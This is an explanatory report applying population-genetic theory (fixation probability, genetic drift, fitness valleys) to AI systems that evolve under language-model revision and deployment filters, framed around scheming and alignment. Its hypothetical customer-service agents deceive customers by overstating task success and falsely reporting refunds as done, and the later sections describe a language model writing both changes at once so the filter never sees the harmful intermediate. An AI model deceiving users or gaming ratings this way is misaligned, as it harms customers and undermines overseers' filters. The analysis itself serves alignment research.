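# Directed variation from language models and the random-mutation assumption in population genetics

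## Selection, chance and what "random mutation" means

Population genetics is the mathematical study of how the make-up of a population changes from one generation to the next. Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright worked out much of the basic theory in the 1920s and 1930s, before anyone knew what genes were made of, so it has little to do with chemistry. It deals with how many copies of each type exist, how often copying introduces errors, and how the types differ in the number of copies they leave behind. Because it is so general, computer scientists have long applied it to populations of programs.

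In the last few years, programmers have begun to run such copying processes with a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) in place of mutation. The model revises a computer program, a prompt, or the stored notes of an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools over many steps). A test then determines which revisions survive. Population geneticists usually derive their results by assuming that mutations arise without regard to their usefulness. Revisions from a language model asked to improve a program do not fit that assumption, and it is not obvious which results still hold.

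### A population of one hundred

A hypothetical dish of bacteria holds exactly 100 cells because it has food for no more. Bacteria are haploid, meaning each cell has one copy of each gene. When a cell divides, the daughters are nearly always exact copies, but occasionally an error gives one of them a different version of a gene. Such differences between cells are called variation. The daughter passes the altered gene on to its descendants, which is inheritance. If the altered gene helps a cell digest the food slightly better, cells with it will on average leave more descendants than cells without it, which is selection.

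In this report, a variant is one version of anything that is copied and changed. In this section it is a genome, and later it is a program, a prompt, an agent's memory or a set of model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). The selection coefficient, s, measures a variant's relative advantage in being copied. If an ordinary cell leaves one descendant per generation on average and a cell with the variant leaves 1.05, then s = 0.05. The coefficient is negative for a harmful variant and zero for a neutral one.

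In real populations, a single cell can die for reasons that have nothing to do with its genes, so a variant's spread depends on chance as well as on its average advantage. If only averages mattered, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers would grow by 5% each generation, and a variant that began in one cell of the hundred would always occupy 99 of them after about 190 generations.

The Wright–Fisher model is the standard way to model chance. The population has a fixed size N and its generations do not overlap. The model fills each of the N places in the next generation by copying a parent drawn at random from the present one. The draws are with replacement, so one parent may be copied four times and another never. *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations* (Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth, 2026) describes the usual order of events, in which mutation and selection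 adjust the frequencies before the random draw. If carriers make up a fraction p of the population, each draw picks a carrier with probability p(1 + s)/(1 + ps), and the number of carriers in the next generation follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin.

When one member of a population of 100 carries a new neutral variant, each draw for the next generation misses that carrier with probability 0.99. The probability that all 100 draws miss it is 0.99^100, so about 37% of new neutral variants disappear after one generation. A 5% advantage lowers this only to about 35%.

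Chance still matters when the variant is common. If 50 of 100 individuals carry it, the number of carriers in the next generation has a standard deviation of 5. An advantage of 5% adds about 1.2 carriers on average, and an advantage of 0.1% adds about a fortieth of one. Genetic drift is the random change in variant frequencies that occurs because a population is finite. It has no preferred direction. Acting alone, it eventually makes the population uniform, because a variant that falls to zero copies cannot come back, and one that reaches N copies is the only one left, an outcome geneticists call fixation.

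Real populations fluctuate in size, and a few parents may produce most of the offspring. Both make genetic drift stronger than a head count would suggest. The effective population size, N_e, is the size of an idealised Wright–Fisher population that would show the same amount of drift as the real one. Population geneticists use N_e instead of the head count when they compare selection with chance.

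### The chance of taking over

How likely is a single new variant to reach fixation? Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, gave the general solution, treating the variant's frequency as a quantity that moves continuously under a steady push from selection and a random jitter from sampling. He wrote the formula for organisms with two copies of each gene, but noted that the derivation covers haploid and asexual ones too. Servajean and Bitbol (2023), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, use the haploid version:

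P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

The fraction is undefined at s = 0, but its limit is 1/N, as it should be: if no variant has an advantage, each of the N individuals is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population. Strictly, the formula holds only for large N and small s, but it is a good approximation well outside that range. For N = 100, it gives the following values.

| Selection coefficient s | N × s | Chance of fixation | Compared with neutral |
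|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −5 | 0.0005% | 0.0005 times |
| −0.01 | −1 | 0.32% | 0.32 times |
| −0.001 | −0.1 | 0.90% | 0.90 times |
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1 times |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3 times |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5% | 9.5 times |

In a population of this size, a variant with an advantage of 0.1% has a 1.1% chance of taking over, and one with a disadvantage of 0.1% has a 0.9% chance, so the two are close to interchangeable. An advantage of 5% raises the chance to about 9.5%, far above the neutral figure. Even so, roughly nine in ten variants with that advantage die out, most of them in the first few generations, when only a few copies exist.

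The formula puts the drift threshold at Ns of about 1. When s is small, the numerator is about 2s. If Ns is well above 1, e^(−2Ns) is close to zero and the denominator is close to 1, so the chance of fixation is about 2s, a result Haldane had already reached in 1927. It then depends on the size of the advantage but not on population size. If Ns is well below 1, the denominator is about 2Ns, so s cancels and the chance of fixation is about 1/N, the same as for a neutral variant.

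A rougher argument also shows why the product Ns should matter. A constant advantage s pushes a variant's frequency in the same direction every generation, so its effect over t generations grows in proportion to s × t. Random steps partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only as the square root of t/N. Genetic drift takes roughly N generations to carry a variant through the whole population. Over that time, the effect of selection reaches about Ns and that of drift about 1, and the larger of the two mostly determines the variant's fate.

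Selection reliably acts on a difference only when |s| times N_e is about 1 or more. The database paper *GTDrift* likewise describes variants for which this product is below 1 as effectively neutral. The threshold is gradual. At Ns = 1, a helpful variant is a bit more than twice as likely to fix as a neutral one, and an equally harmful variant is still about a third as likely. The effect of selection depends on the population's size as much as on the variant. The 0.1% advantage that hardly mattered among 100 cells gives a fixation chance of 0.2% among 10,000, which is twenty times the neutral chance in a population of that size.

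### The supply of new variants

A variant has to exist before it can spread. If each copying event produces a new variant with probability μ, the mutation rate, then a population of N produces about N × μ new variants per generation, which is called the mutation supply. Servajean and Bitbol combine it with the fixation formula in the origin–fixation approach, where the rate at which variants take over is the rate at which they arise times the chance that each one fixes. For neutral variants this is Nμ × 1/N = μ, and population size cancels. For variants well above the drift threshold it is about 2Nμs. Large populations benefit both from producing more variants and from responding more reliably to small advantages.

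Usually only a small share of new variants are helpful. Suppose that N = 100 and μ = 1 in 10,000, so that a new variant arises every hundred generations, and that one in a thousand of these has s = 0.05 while the rest are useless. A helpful variant then arises every 100,000 generations, and since 9.5% of them fix, a takeover happens about once in a million generations. If one in ten new variants is helpful instead, a takeover happens about every 10,500 generations. Takeovers are more frequent because helpful variants arise a hundred times as often, while each one's chance of fixing is still 9.5%.

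This multiplication works when mutations are rare (Nμ much less than 1), because each variant is then fixed or lost before the next one appears. If many variants appear at once, they compete, and beneficial ones are lost because better ones are spreading at the same time.

### Two senses of "random"

When biologists say that mutation is random, they can mean two things that are easily confused. One is that a mutation's chance of arising does not depend on whether it would help the organism. The other is that every possible mutation is equally likely. A loaded die is random only in the first sense. Some faces come up more often than others, but a four is no more likely when a player needs one.

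Mutations are generally random with respect to fitness, but they are not all equally likely. *Bacterial mutation dynamics emerging insights into virulence evolution and drug resistance* (Alsalamah, 2026), a review of 846 studies, describes both patterns in bacteria, where copying errors and repair mechanisms make some kinds of change much more likely than others and some stretches of the genome much more mutable. This mutation bias can affect which adaptations a population ends up with, and evolutionary theory has its own ways of handling it. Blind variation therefore means variation that arises without regard to whether it will help, even if some changes are more likely than others. Directed variation means that the source makes helpful changes more likely because it has information about what would help.

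The classic evidence for the blindness of mutation comes from a 1943 experiment. Flooding a bacterial culture with a lethal virus clears the liquid, but some hours later it often turns cloudy again with the descendants of a few resistant survivors. In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) set out two explanations. The first is that resistance arises by mutation at any time while the culture is growing, and the virus only exposes the cells that already have it. The second is that each cell has a small chance of surviving the attack, and the encounter itself makes the survivor and its offspring immune. Retesting the survivors can't distinguish the two, because both predict a few resistant colonies whose descendants are also resistant.

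The two explanations predict different amounts of variation between cultures. If the virus causes the change, every cell has the same small chance of becoming resistant at the moment of exposure, and the numbers of survivors should follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If mutations happen earlier, the number of resistant cells depends on when they happen. A mutation ten divisions before the test leaves about a thousand resistant cells, while one two divisions before leaves four. Most cultures should then contain few or no resistant cells, and an occasional culture should contain a great many. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which returns less than the stake to most players and a jackpot to a few.

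They first checked their counting method by taking ten samples from a single culture. In one check the mean was 16.7 resistant colonies and the variance was 15, as expected from sampling alone. Then they grew many small cultures separately. In the most informative experiment, they tested the whole of each of 87 cultures. The mean was 28.6 resistant bacteria per culture and the variance was 6,431, over two hundred times the variance expected under the second hypothesis. Twenty-nine cultures had no resistant cells, and four had more than 200 each.

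The same data give an estimate of the mutation supply. If a third of cultures have no mutation, the average number per culture must be about 1.1. With about 240 million bacteria in each culture, that is roughly three resistance mutations per billion divisions. Mutations this rare still occur about once per culture because each culture contains so many bacteria.

Luria and Delbrück limited their conclusion to one virus and one bacterial strain, adding, "It remains to be seen whether or not this is the general rule." Joshua and Esther Lederberg soon reached the same answer for antibiotics, using replica plating to show directly that resistant mutants were present before the bacteria had met the drug. Still, the caution was sensible. Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017), in *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, reanalyzed the 1943 counts with modern statistics and compared three models: mutation before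 exposure only, change induced by the virus only, and a mixture. The data rule out the purely induced model but do not separate the other two, which do about equally well after a penalty for the mixture's extra parameter. In one of the two large experiments, the best-fitting mixture had an induced rate a little over a fifth as high as the spontaneous one. The fluctuation test therefore supports the view that mutation in that system is mostly blind, but it does not exclude some directed contribution.

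Biologists have since found directed variation in bacteria. About half of them have CRISPR systems, which store fragments of an invading virus's DNA and use them to recognise the virus later, so the heritable change is specific to the threat that caused it. Greenspan and Kukan (2024) point out in *Historical Highlight* that the strain Luria and Delbrück used had no working CRISPR system, apparently by luck. A working one would have made their results harder to interpret. The review *What is mutation?* recounts another apparent case, John Cairns's proposal in the 1980s that starving bacteria produce the very mutations they need. According to the review, biologists now explain the observations behind it by stress responses that raise the mutation rate. These responses supply more mutations when they may be useful, but do not direct them toward what the bacteria need.

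### A language model as the source of variants

A proposer is whatever produces new variants, be it copying error or a language model asked to revise a parent. Programs that use a language model in this way now have a fairly standard design. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, describe it as a loop with four stages, common to systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which have found new mathematical constructions and improved on long-standing algorithms:

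1. A database holds a population of candidate programs, each with its score and usually a record of the edits that produced it.
2. The system picks one or more parents at random, with the odds in favour of high scorers.
3. The language model reads the parent, works out what its algorithm does, and writes a child, typically as a targeted edit. With two or more parents it can combine their ideas.
4. An evaluation function runs the child and scores it, the child goes into the database, and the loop starts again.

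Some versions of the loop split the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange a member, which helps keep the programs from all becoming the same. Simpler versions keep a child only if it beats its parent. All versions need a candidate that a computer can run and a score that it can calculate without human help.

The process includes variation, inheritance and selection, and its second and fourth stages would be familiar to any population geneticist. The third stage is new. Liang and colleagues contrast the random mutations of older evolutionary algorithms with the language model's edits, which they call deliberate and semantically meaningful. If a parent program that plans delivery routes crashes whenever two stops share an address, random changes to its symbols will produce children that nearly all fail to run. A language model given the error message will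 quite likely write the missing check on the first attempt. This is much closer to the hypothesis that Luria and Delbrück rejected for their bacteria in 1943, that the heritable change comes in response to the challenge.

Variation is not always directed when AI is involved. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues evolve a population of language models by merging the weights of different parents and adding small random changes. These mutations are as blind as those in a bacterium. A language model that rewrites an agent's instructions to serve one goal can also alter another trait that it had no information about, so the variation it proposes can be directed with respect to one trait and blind with respect to another.

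### From cells to deployed agents

The same quantities apply outside the laboratory loop. A deployment filter is any test or choice that decides which versions of an AI system people keep, copy or use. Suppose a firm runs 100 customer-service agents, each with its own prompt and accumulated notes. Every week it replaces them all with copies of the current agents, and those that customers rated highly are more likely to be copied. Here N is 100. If agents with a certain habit are copied 1.05 times as often as ordinary agents, the habit has s = 0.05. The mutation rate μ is the chance that a copy differs from its parent because someone edited the prompt or the notes changed during use.

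The table of fixation chances then applies unchanged. Suppose the habit is a tendency to overstate how well a task went, and that it raises customers' ratings slightly. With an advantage of 0.1%, the habit has almost the same chance of spreading through all 100 agents as a neutral change, such as one in punctuation. With an advantage of 5%, it is more than nine times as likely to do so as a neutral change, even though nobody chose it. It will probably still die out.

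Researchers have begun to apply the mathematics of population genetics to language models, and in places it fits closely. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) studies n-gram models, very simple language models that predict the next word from the previous few. Each model learns from text produced by earlier ones. With finite samples, the process is a Wright–Fisher model with its own effective population size, and rare words disappear from the vocabulary just as rare variants disappear from a small population. The post *value dynamics* describes a more applied project, which gave a model a particular value and then repeatedly trained it on those of its own answers that a judge selected. Two measurements from the first round predicted where the value ended up: how widely the candidate answers varied, and how closely the judge's choices tracked the value. *The evolution of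 sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a general population-genetic framework for successive generations of models.

The mapping is looser for deployed agents, and N is probably its least reliable part. The relevant quantity is the effective population size, N_e, which can be much smaller than N because copying in software can be extremely unequal. If the firm runs 1,000 agents but restocks from only the ten best every tenth week, its N_e is about 92, because long-run N_e is a harmonic mean and the smallest generations dominate it. Noise in the test also lowers N_e. *Not Quite Lost in Translation*, a study of errors in protein production, represents random variation in reproductive success as a smaller population, N_e = N/(1 + e²), where e is the standard deviation of fitness divided by its mean. If the same adjustment holds for a deployment filter, a filter noisy enough that e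 = 3 makes 100 agents behave like ten.

The method of copying matters too. In the Moran model, where individuals are replaced one at a time, a clearly favoured variant fixes with a probability of about s, half the Wright–Fisher figure. Servajean and Bitbol trace the factor of two to a difference in how much the number of offspring varies. This changes the constant but leaves the threshold roughly the same. The formula fails under other methods. A firm that scores every version on a noiseless test and installs the winner everywhere will fix a slightly better version in one step, with no drift threshold below which small differences stop mattering. Real tests are noisy, so pure cases must be rare, but many firms replace a whole fleet at once.

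The selection coefficient s can also change over time, because tests get updated, customers change their minds, and a habit that works while it is rare may stop working when every agent has it. Kimura found that randomly fluctuating selection can eliminate a variant that is advantageous on average, even from a very large population. In his example, the mean advantage is a tenth of the variance in s, and a variant that starts at a frequency of 1% has about a 3% chance of fixation. Sometimes fixation is the wrong outcome to look for. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who run AI assistants and imitate more successful peers. With moderate selection and some mutation, no strategy takes over, and the population fluctuates around a typical mix.

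Using a language model to propose variants changes the mutation rate, μ, more than any other parameter. μ is tiny in biology, but every child in a program-evolution loop is a revision, so μ is close to 1 and Nμ is close to the population size, N. This is far from the regime in which variants arise and are fixed or lost one at a time. The classical formulas also treat the supply of variants and their usefulness as separate inputs, but the two are connected when the model uses the scores to propose variants.

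The theory bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend. A central worry in alignment is scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims while hiding this from its overseers. Although people usually picture scheming as a product of training, deployed agents also change after training, through edited prompts, accumulated memories and revised code, and deployment filters keep some of these changes and discard others. This raises the question of whether small random changes and a filter could add up to strategic behaviour that nobody designed.

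Some argue that the population-genetic thresholds still apply, because the fixation formula starts with an existing variant and has no term for its origin. Others reply that an intelligent proposer escapes these limits because it can make several interdependent changes in a single revision. This lets it cross a fitness valley, where changes that help together do harm when made one at a time. A third view accepts that model proposals are directed but holds that they are too similar to one another to change a population very much.

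## The case that the thresholds still apply

The case for keeping the thresholds is that the fixation formula has no term for a variant's origin. Suppose two customer-service agents have the same new sentence in their prompts. One got it through a copying error, and the other got it from a language model that had read a hundred customer complaints. Customers will respond to both agents in the same way, so the sentence has the same selection coefficient, s, in each and the same chance of spreading. On this view, the drift threshold still applies when variation is directed, because it concerns what happens to a variant after it arises.

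### Arrival and spread

The argument uses the origin–fixation split between arrival and spread:

rate of takeovers = Nμ × P(s, N_e)

Here P is the chance of fixation. *Modeling evolution using the probability of fixation* (McCandlish and Stoltzfus, 2014) traces the history of this product. Haldane, Fisher and Wright all had formulas for P by 1931, but McCandlish and Stoltzfus found no model built on the product before 1969. They also suggest that the product might apply wherever discrete events introduce new heritable types, such as migration, infection or the transfer of genes between species. None of these is a copying error, and an edit by a language model seems to qualify too.

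A language model can change how many variants arrive and which values of s they have. It can't change P for a given s and N_e. Suppose that it writes small edits affecting a trait it has no information about, so that equal numbers of edits raise and lower an agent's copying rate by 0.1%. In a population of 100, about 55% of the edits that take over will be helpful ones, against 50% if there were no selection at all. If the model writes ten times as many edits, there will be more takeovers, but the helpful share will stay at about 55%. With an effective population of 1,000, it would be 88%. (If the edits lean one way to begin with, the takeovers will lean that way too, but the filter deserves little of the credit.)

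The product can be used to calculate speed only when variants are rare. McCandlish and Stoltzfus derive the condition by counting the new mutations that arrive while one neutral mutation drifts to fixation. For haploids this count is roughly 2N²μ, and it should be far below 1. In a program-evolution loop with N = 100 and μ close to 1, it is about 20,000, so the product gives a poor estimate of how fast such a loop improves.

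The drift threshold depends less on mutations being rare. McCandlish and Stoltzfus note that whether evolution is neutral depends mainly on how large the fitness differences are relative to population size, while the rarity of mutations depends on the mutation rate. If anything, constant revision makes small advantages harder to keep. Suppose a variant has an advantage of s = 0.05, but one copy in ten loses the variant when the language model rewrites that passage. While the variant is rare, its numbers change by a factor of 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 per generation, so it declines despite its advantage.

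### The same limit in a noisy filter

A deployment filter runs into the same problem even when it compares only two versions. Say that one version of an agent passes 90% of its tasks and another passes 91%. If a firm tries each version n times, the standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is

√((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.91 × 0.09) / n) ≈ 0.415 / √n

Each version needs about 6,600 trials for a difference of one percentage point to equal 1.96 standard errors. With 100 trials each, the standard error is about four points, and a firm that keeps the higher scorer and breaks ties at random will choose the better version only about 60% of the time. With 1,000 trials each, that rises to about 78%. These figures are the same whether the better version came from a language model or from a typing error.

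This trial requirement is close to a restatement of the drift threshold. If each pass produces one copy, the better version has s = 0.91/0.90 − 1, or about 0.011, and the threshold falls at an effective population of about 90. A population repeats the comparison every generation, so its size isn't directly comparable to the 6,600 trials per version. A population of 90 makes 8,100 copies in the roughly 90 generations that genetic drift takes to spread a variant through it, while the two-version test uses about 13,200 trials in total. Both totals grow with the inverse square of the difference between the versions, so halving the difference quadruples the trials or copies needed.

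Uneven copying adds more noise. According to *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, the chance of fixation in a large population is about 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. That variance is close to 1 in the Wright–Fisher model. Suppose a firm replaces its 10,000 agents each round with copies of a tenth of them, chosen mostly by luck. The variance is then about 10, and a variant with a 5% advantage has roughly a 1% chance of taking over instead of 10%.

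### Genetic drift among language models

Giorgio Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, tests part of this mathematics on learning systems in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*. His minimal model represents a learner's knowledge as a list of items, each with a probability. To produce a child, the program draws n items at random from the parent's distribution and sets the child's probabilities to the frequencies in that sample. This is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, except that the individuals are training examples, not models. An item missing from the sample is lost permanently. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random draws give different items, falls on average by a fraction 1/n each generation. With n = 200, it halves in about 138 generations.

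Gilestro then adds m verified real examples to each generation's training set, which has the same effect as immigration from a population that never changes. As long as m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real example per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95%, whether the rest of the training set holds 200 examples or two million. Diversity depends on the number of real examples rather than their share because a larger inherited sample dilutes them but weakens genetic drift by the same factor.

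Overall diversity can stay high while rare items disappear. If an item makes up one in 10,000 real examples, a batch of 10,000 has only a 63% chance of containing it, and if the batch contains a single copy, the next round of sampling can still miss it.

Trained neural networks follow the Wright–Fisher model less exactly. Two networks that generate sequences assigned some probability to items absent from their training data, so they lost diversity more slowly than the model predicts. An image generator trained on handwritten digits concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. Over fifteen generations without real data, it went from thirty kinds of digit to one, but with about 10% real data it kept all thirty. Gilestro could reproduce both departures by adding one adjustable parameter to the model's copying step.

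None of this tests the drift threshold, because no item in the core model has an advantage (s is zero) and nobody asks the learner to improve anything. Gilestro doesn't address the argument about directed variation either. His results do show that finite samples remove rare knowledge much as they remove rare genes, though researchers have to measure a correction for each type of network.

Tanaka's *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) comes closer to testing the threshold. In its experiments, copies of GPT-4o play a naming game with no reward and no right answer. At each step a program picks a speaker and a listener at random, the speaker calls an object either "Dog" or "Cat", and the listener adds the exchange to its memory. The winning name varied from run to run with eight agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800 because the model had a slight bias toward it.

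Tanaka explains the change with a simplified model in which a small bias h competes with sampling noise. The favoured name wins with probability about 1/(1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α, m is the number of names in each message, and α measures how far one message shifts the listener. Kimura's theory gives the same curve, with Ns in place of Γ, for a variant that starts in half the population. The winner goes from random to consistent when N is around α/(m|h|), just as the drift threshold comes when N is around 1/|s|.

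This is probably the most direct evidence that a population of language models has a drift threshold, but it is limited. The agents copy one of two words and do not revise anything to improve it. The bias is also in how the agents speak, whereas a deployed system would have a separate filter. The comparison between 8 and 800 agents varies only the population size, so the predicted dependence on the strength of the bias rests on the theory.

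### Defects too small to remove

The threshold applies to harmful variants as well as beneficial ones. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* notes that, in haploid populations, selection is too weak to remove variants whose disadvantage is below 1/N_e.

Michael Lynch's "drift barrier" hypothesis builds on this. Selection refines a trait, such as the accuracy of DNA copying, until the next improvement is too small for selection to favor reliably, given the population's size. Species with larger effective populations should then have lower mutation rates. *Wanted*, a paper on the evolution of biological noise, reports that mutation rates across cellular life fit this prediction, with population size statistically accounting for about 80% of the variation (r² of about 0.8). The correlation could have other causes, but it suggests that the threshold matters outside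 simple models. If the same holds for AI agents, a better proposer would bring them to the barrier sooner without moving it.

An essay on the site *Fruit of Preterition* uses the condition |s|N_e ≥ 1 in a theory meant eventually for AI. Its author wrote it in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, with Richard Ngo as mentor. The theory, which the author calls "coalitional Darwinism", is an account of how separate replicators come to form a single individual, as genes do in a cell. The condition limits how well selection on the whole can control the parts.

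In one toy model, a part gains an advantage s by doing something that puts the whole at a disadvantage of r × s. Selection among the parts favours this behaviour if s is above 1/N_part, and selection among the wholes fails to stop it if r × s is below 1/N_whole, where N_part and N_whole are the effective population sizes of parts and wholes. With 10,000 parts, 100 wholes and r = 1, any such behaviour with s between 0.0001 and 0.01 can arise and persist. The author concludes that some internal conflict is normal even in a well-adapted individual.

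In another toy model of whether selection can favour long-term strategies, a variant has an immediate fitness disadvantage s but a larger benefit b over a longer period. The population can keep the variant if its effective size, N_e, lies between 1/b and 1/s, because genetic drift then outweighs the disadvantage but not the benefit. For a disadvantage of 0.1% and a benefit of 5%, that range is 20 to 1,000. The author calls the derivation very heuristic, but if it is roughly right, a small population is not always a safeguard against strategies with delayed benefits.

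The author hopes to apply these ideas to circuits in language models but leaves the derivation for neural networks to later posts. The essay therefore gives a reason to think the threshold could matter inside an AI system, but no evidence yet that it does. Its models also describe mutation and selection in general, not a proposer that writes variants for a purpose.

### Larger changes

One objection is that this mathematics, even if correct, may not constrain a language model much. Genetic drift swamps small advantages, but a good proposer writes changes with large s. If a bug makes an agent fail 40% of its tasks and a language model fixes most of it, the pass rate might rise from 60% to 90%. That gives s = 0.5, so Ns is 50 in a population of 100, far above the threshold. A firm comparing the two versions directly would need only about 15 trials of each.

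Even then, a fix that starts in a single agent may be lost. The rule that a variant fixes with probability 2s would make success certain for this fix, which has s = 0.5, but the rule works only for small s. In the simulations in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, the probability is close to 2s when s is small and falls further below it as s grows. In the Wright–Fisher model, this fix would succeed about 58% of the time. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* points out that even highly beneficial variants can be lost early. A variant that doubles an agent's copying rate still dies out about 20% of the time. A firm can avoid most of this risk by installing the fix in many agents at once.

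A more serious problem is that large improvements run out. If agents are copied in proportion to their pass rate, one that passes 60% of its tasks can increase its copying rate by up to 67%, but one that passes 99% can increase it by only about 1%. In an effective population of 100, every improvement still available to the second agent is at or below the drift threshold, however good the proposer is. A harder test makes large values of s possible again, so the reply is most convincing early on, or where people keep raising the standard.

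Large changes can also carry small ones with them, which geneticists call hitchhiking. A firm copies a revision whole, and a language model often changes several things in one revision. A habit that lowers an agent's copying rate by 0.1% has, by itself, a 0.9% chance of taking over a population of 100. If it comes in the same revision as a 5% improvement, the net advantage is about 4.9% and the chance rises to about 9.3%. The threshold still holds for the revision as a whole, but it is a poor guide to whether any particular habit in the revision will spread.

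### Repeated introductions

Most helpful variants die out while they are rare, but a language model can propose the same one again. At s = 0.01, each introduction into a large population gives the variant about a 2% chance of spreading. If the model introduces the variant 100 separate times, the chance that at least one introduction succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. About 35 introductions give an even chance.

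McCandlish and Stoltzfus note that Haldane and others first used the probability of fixation to ask how many times an advantageous mutation must appear before it is fairly sure to spread. Undirected mutations also recur. *Frail Hypotheses in Evolutionary Biology* considers an animal population of 100,000 with a mutation rate of one in 100 million per site. Any particular mutation would occur well over a hundred times in the period that one neutral variant typically needs to reach fixation. A language model changes the pace of recurrence, since it may propose the same idea every few revisions.

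Repeated introductions are less useful below the drift threshold. The following table gives the chances for a population of 100, assuming that each introduction starts in one agent and either spreads to every agent or disappears before the next begins.

| Selection coefficient s | One introduction spreads | At least one of 100 spreads |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.32% | 27% |
| −0.001 | 0.90% | 60% |
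| 0 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | 67% |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 90% |

With 100 attempts, a variant with a 0.1% advantage probably takes over, but so does one with a 0.1% disadvantage. Even a variant with a 1% disadvantage takes over about a quarter of the time. A persistent proposer can therefore recover good variants that were lost by chance, but it also gives useless and slightly harmful variants many chances to spread. Telling the good variants from the others still takes a larger effective population or more trials per version.

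## The case that a planning proposer finds multi-step strategies far sooner

The drift threshold applies to a variant that already exists. The main argument that language models escape the limits of population genetics is about the wait for such a variant to appear, which can be extremely long when an improvement needs several changes at once.

Suppose that the customer-service agents from the earlier example ask for a rating the day after each conversation. One change makes an agent tell customers that their refund has gone through when it is still pending. Customers have noticed by the next day, so ratings fall. Another change makes the agent ask for the rating at the end of the conversation. This change alone also lowers ratings, because customers are still waiting for their money. An agent with both changes gets higher ratings, because it asks customers who have just heard good news and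 have not had time to check it. A fitness valley therefore lies between agents with neither change and agents with both.

Biology has many candidates for such valleys. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) mentions signalling systems in which a receptor and the molecule that binds to it must change together, cancers that appear only after a series of mutations, and pathogens that need several mutations to escape their hosts' immune response. The paper adds that biologists know very little about which arrangements of peaks and valleys are typical in nature. Very little is known about which arrangements are typical for deployed agents, either.

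### How blind variation gets across

In the simplest fitness valley, individuals with neither change have fitness 1, those with one have 1 − δ, and those with both have 1 + s. Each change arises by copying error with probability μ.

A small population can cross a fitness valley because genetic drift sometimes spreads one harmful change to every individual, and the other change can then arise in any of them. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the fixation formula gives the harmful change a 1.6% chance of spreading this way, about a third of the chance for a neutral change. With N = 10,000 the chance is about 1 in 10^435, so large populations have to cross some other way.

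That route is called stochastic tunnelling. A harmful change arises in one individual, whose descendants stay rare and are dying out. Before they disappear, one of them acquires the other change, and its descendants take over. *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics* (Iwasa, Michor and Nowak, 2004) models the process for cells that turn cancerous in two steps, with mutation rates that are small compared with 1/N. Weissman and colleagues extended the theory to any number of steps and any population size, and their simulations agreed well with it.

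A lineage carrying a harmful intermediate with disadvantage δ contains about 1/δ individuals, summed over all the generations before it disappears. Each has a chance μ of producing an offspring with both changes, and each such offspring has a chance of about 2s of taking over. One new copy of the harmful change therefore leads to a crossing with probability of about 2μs/δ.

If the intermediate is neutral, most successful crossings come from the rare lineages that survive a long time. A neutral lineage lasts for T generations with probability about 1/T. If it does, it grows to about T individuals and contains about T² individuals over its lifetime. A lineage that lasts for about 1/√(μs) generations is large enough that a successful crossing becomes likely. The chance of success is therefore proportional to √(μs), which is much larger than μs because μ is very small.

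Both results are special cases of one formula. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, take it from Weissman and colleagues and double it to fit the Wright–Fisher model:

p = −δ + √(δ² + 4μs)

Here p is the chance that one new copy of the first change leads to a crossing. The crossing rate is p times Nμ, the number of new copies per generation.

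| Intermediate | Condition | Chance p | Crossings per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectively neutral | δ far below 2√(μs) | 2√(μs) | 2Nμ√(μs) |
| Harmful | δ far above 2√(μs) | 2μs/δ | 2Nμ²s/δ |

These rates hold when the population is large enough that tunnelling is more likely than fixation of the intermediate. In the neutral case, that means N above roughly 1/√(μs). The neutral rate also needs Nμ to be well below 1, since otherwise several promising lineages exist at once and the first to arise may not be the one that succeeds.

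An intermediate can be "effectively neutral" here even if its disadvantage exceeds the drift threshold. With μ = 10⁻⁶ and s = 0.05, an intermediate with a disadvantage of 0.01% is only about 20% less likely to lead to a crossing than a neutral one. In a population of 100,000, that disadvantage gives Nδ = 10, ten times the drift threshold. Selection would almost certainly keep such a change from fixing, but it acts too slowly to make a crossing much less likely.

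### A worked comparison

Take a population of N = 10,000 with μ = 10⁻⁶, δ = 0.05 and s = 0.05. The intermediate counts as harmful, because 2√(μs) is only about 0.00045. Ochs and Desai's formula puts the switch from fixation to tunnelling at a population of about 110, so tunnelling is the relevant route. Its rate is the product of three numbers:

- New copies of the first change arise at a rate of Nμ = 0.01 per generation.
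- The chance that such a lineage gains the second change before it dies out is μ/δ, or 1 in 50,000.
- The chance that an individual with both changes then takes over is 2s, or 1 in 10.

The result is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per generation, or one crossing in about 50 million generations.

Now suppose that a language model writes the revisions. It can infer that customers will have noticed by the next day that the refund message is false, and so add the message and move the rating request forward in the same revision. The version with only one of the changes exists only in the model's reasoning, so the filter can't remove it. The filter receives a single new variant with a 5% advantage.

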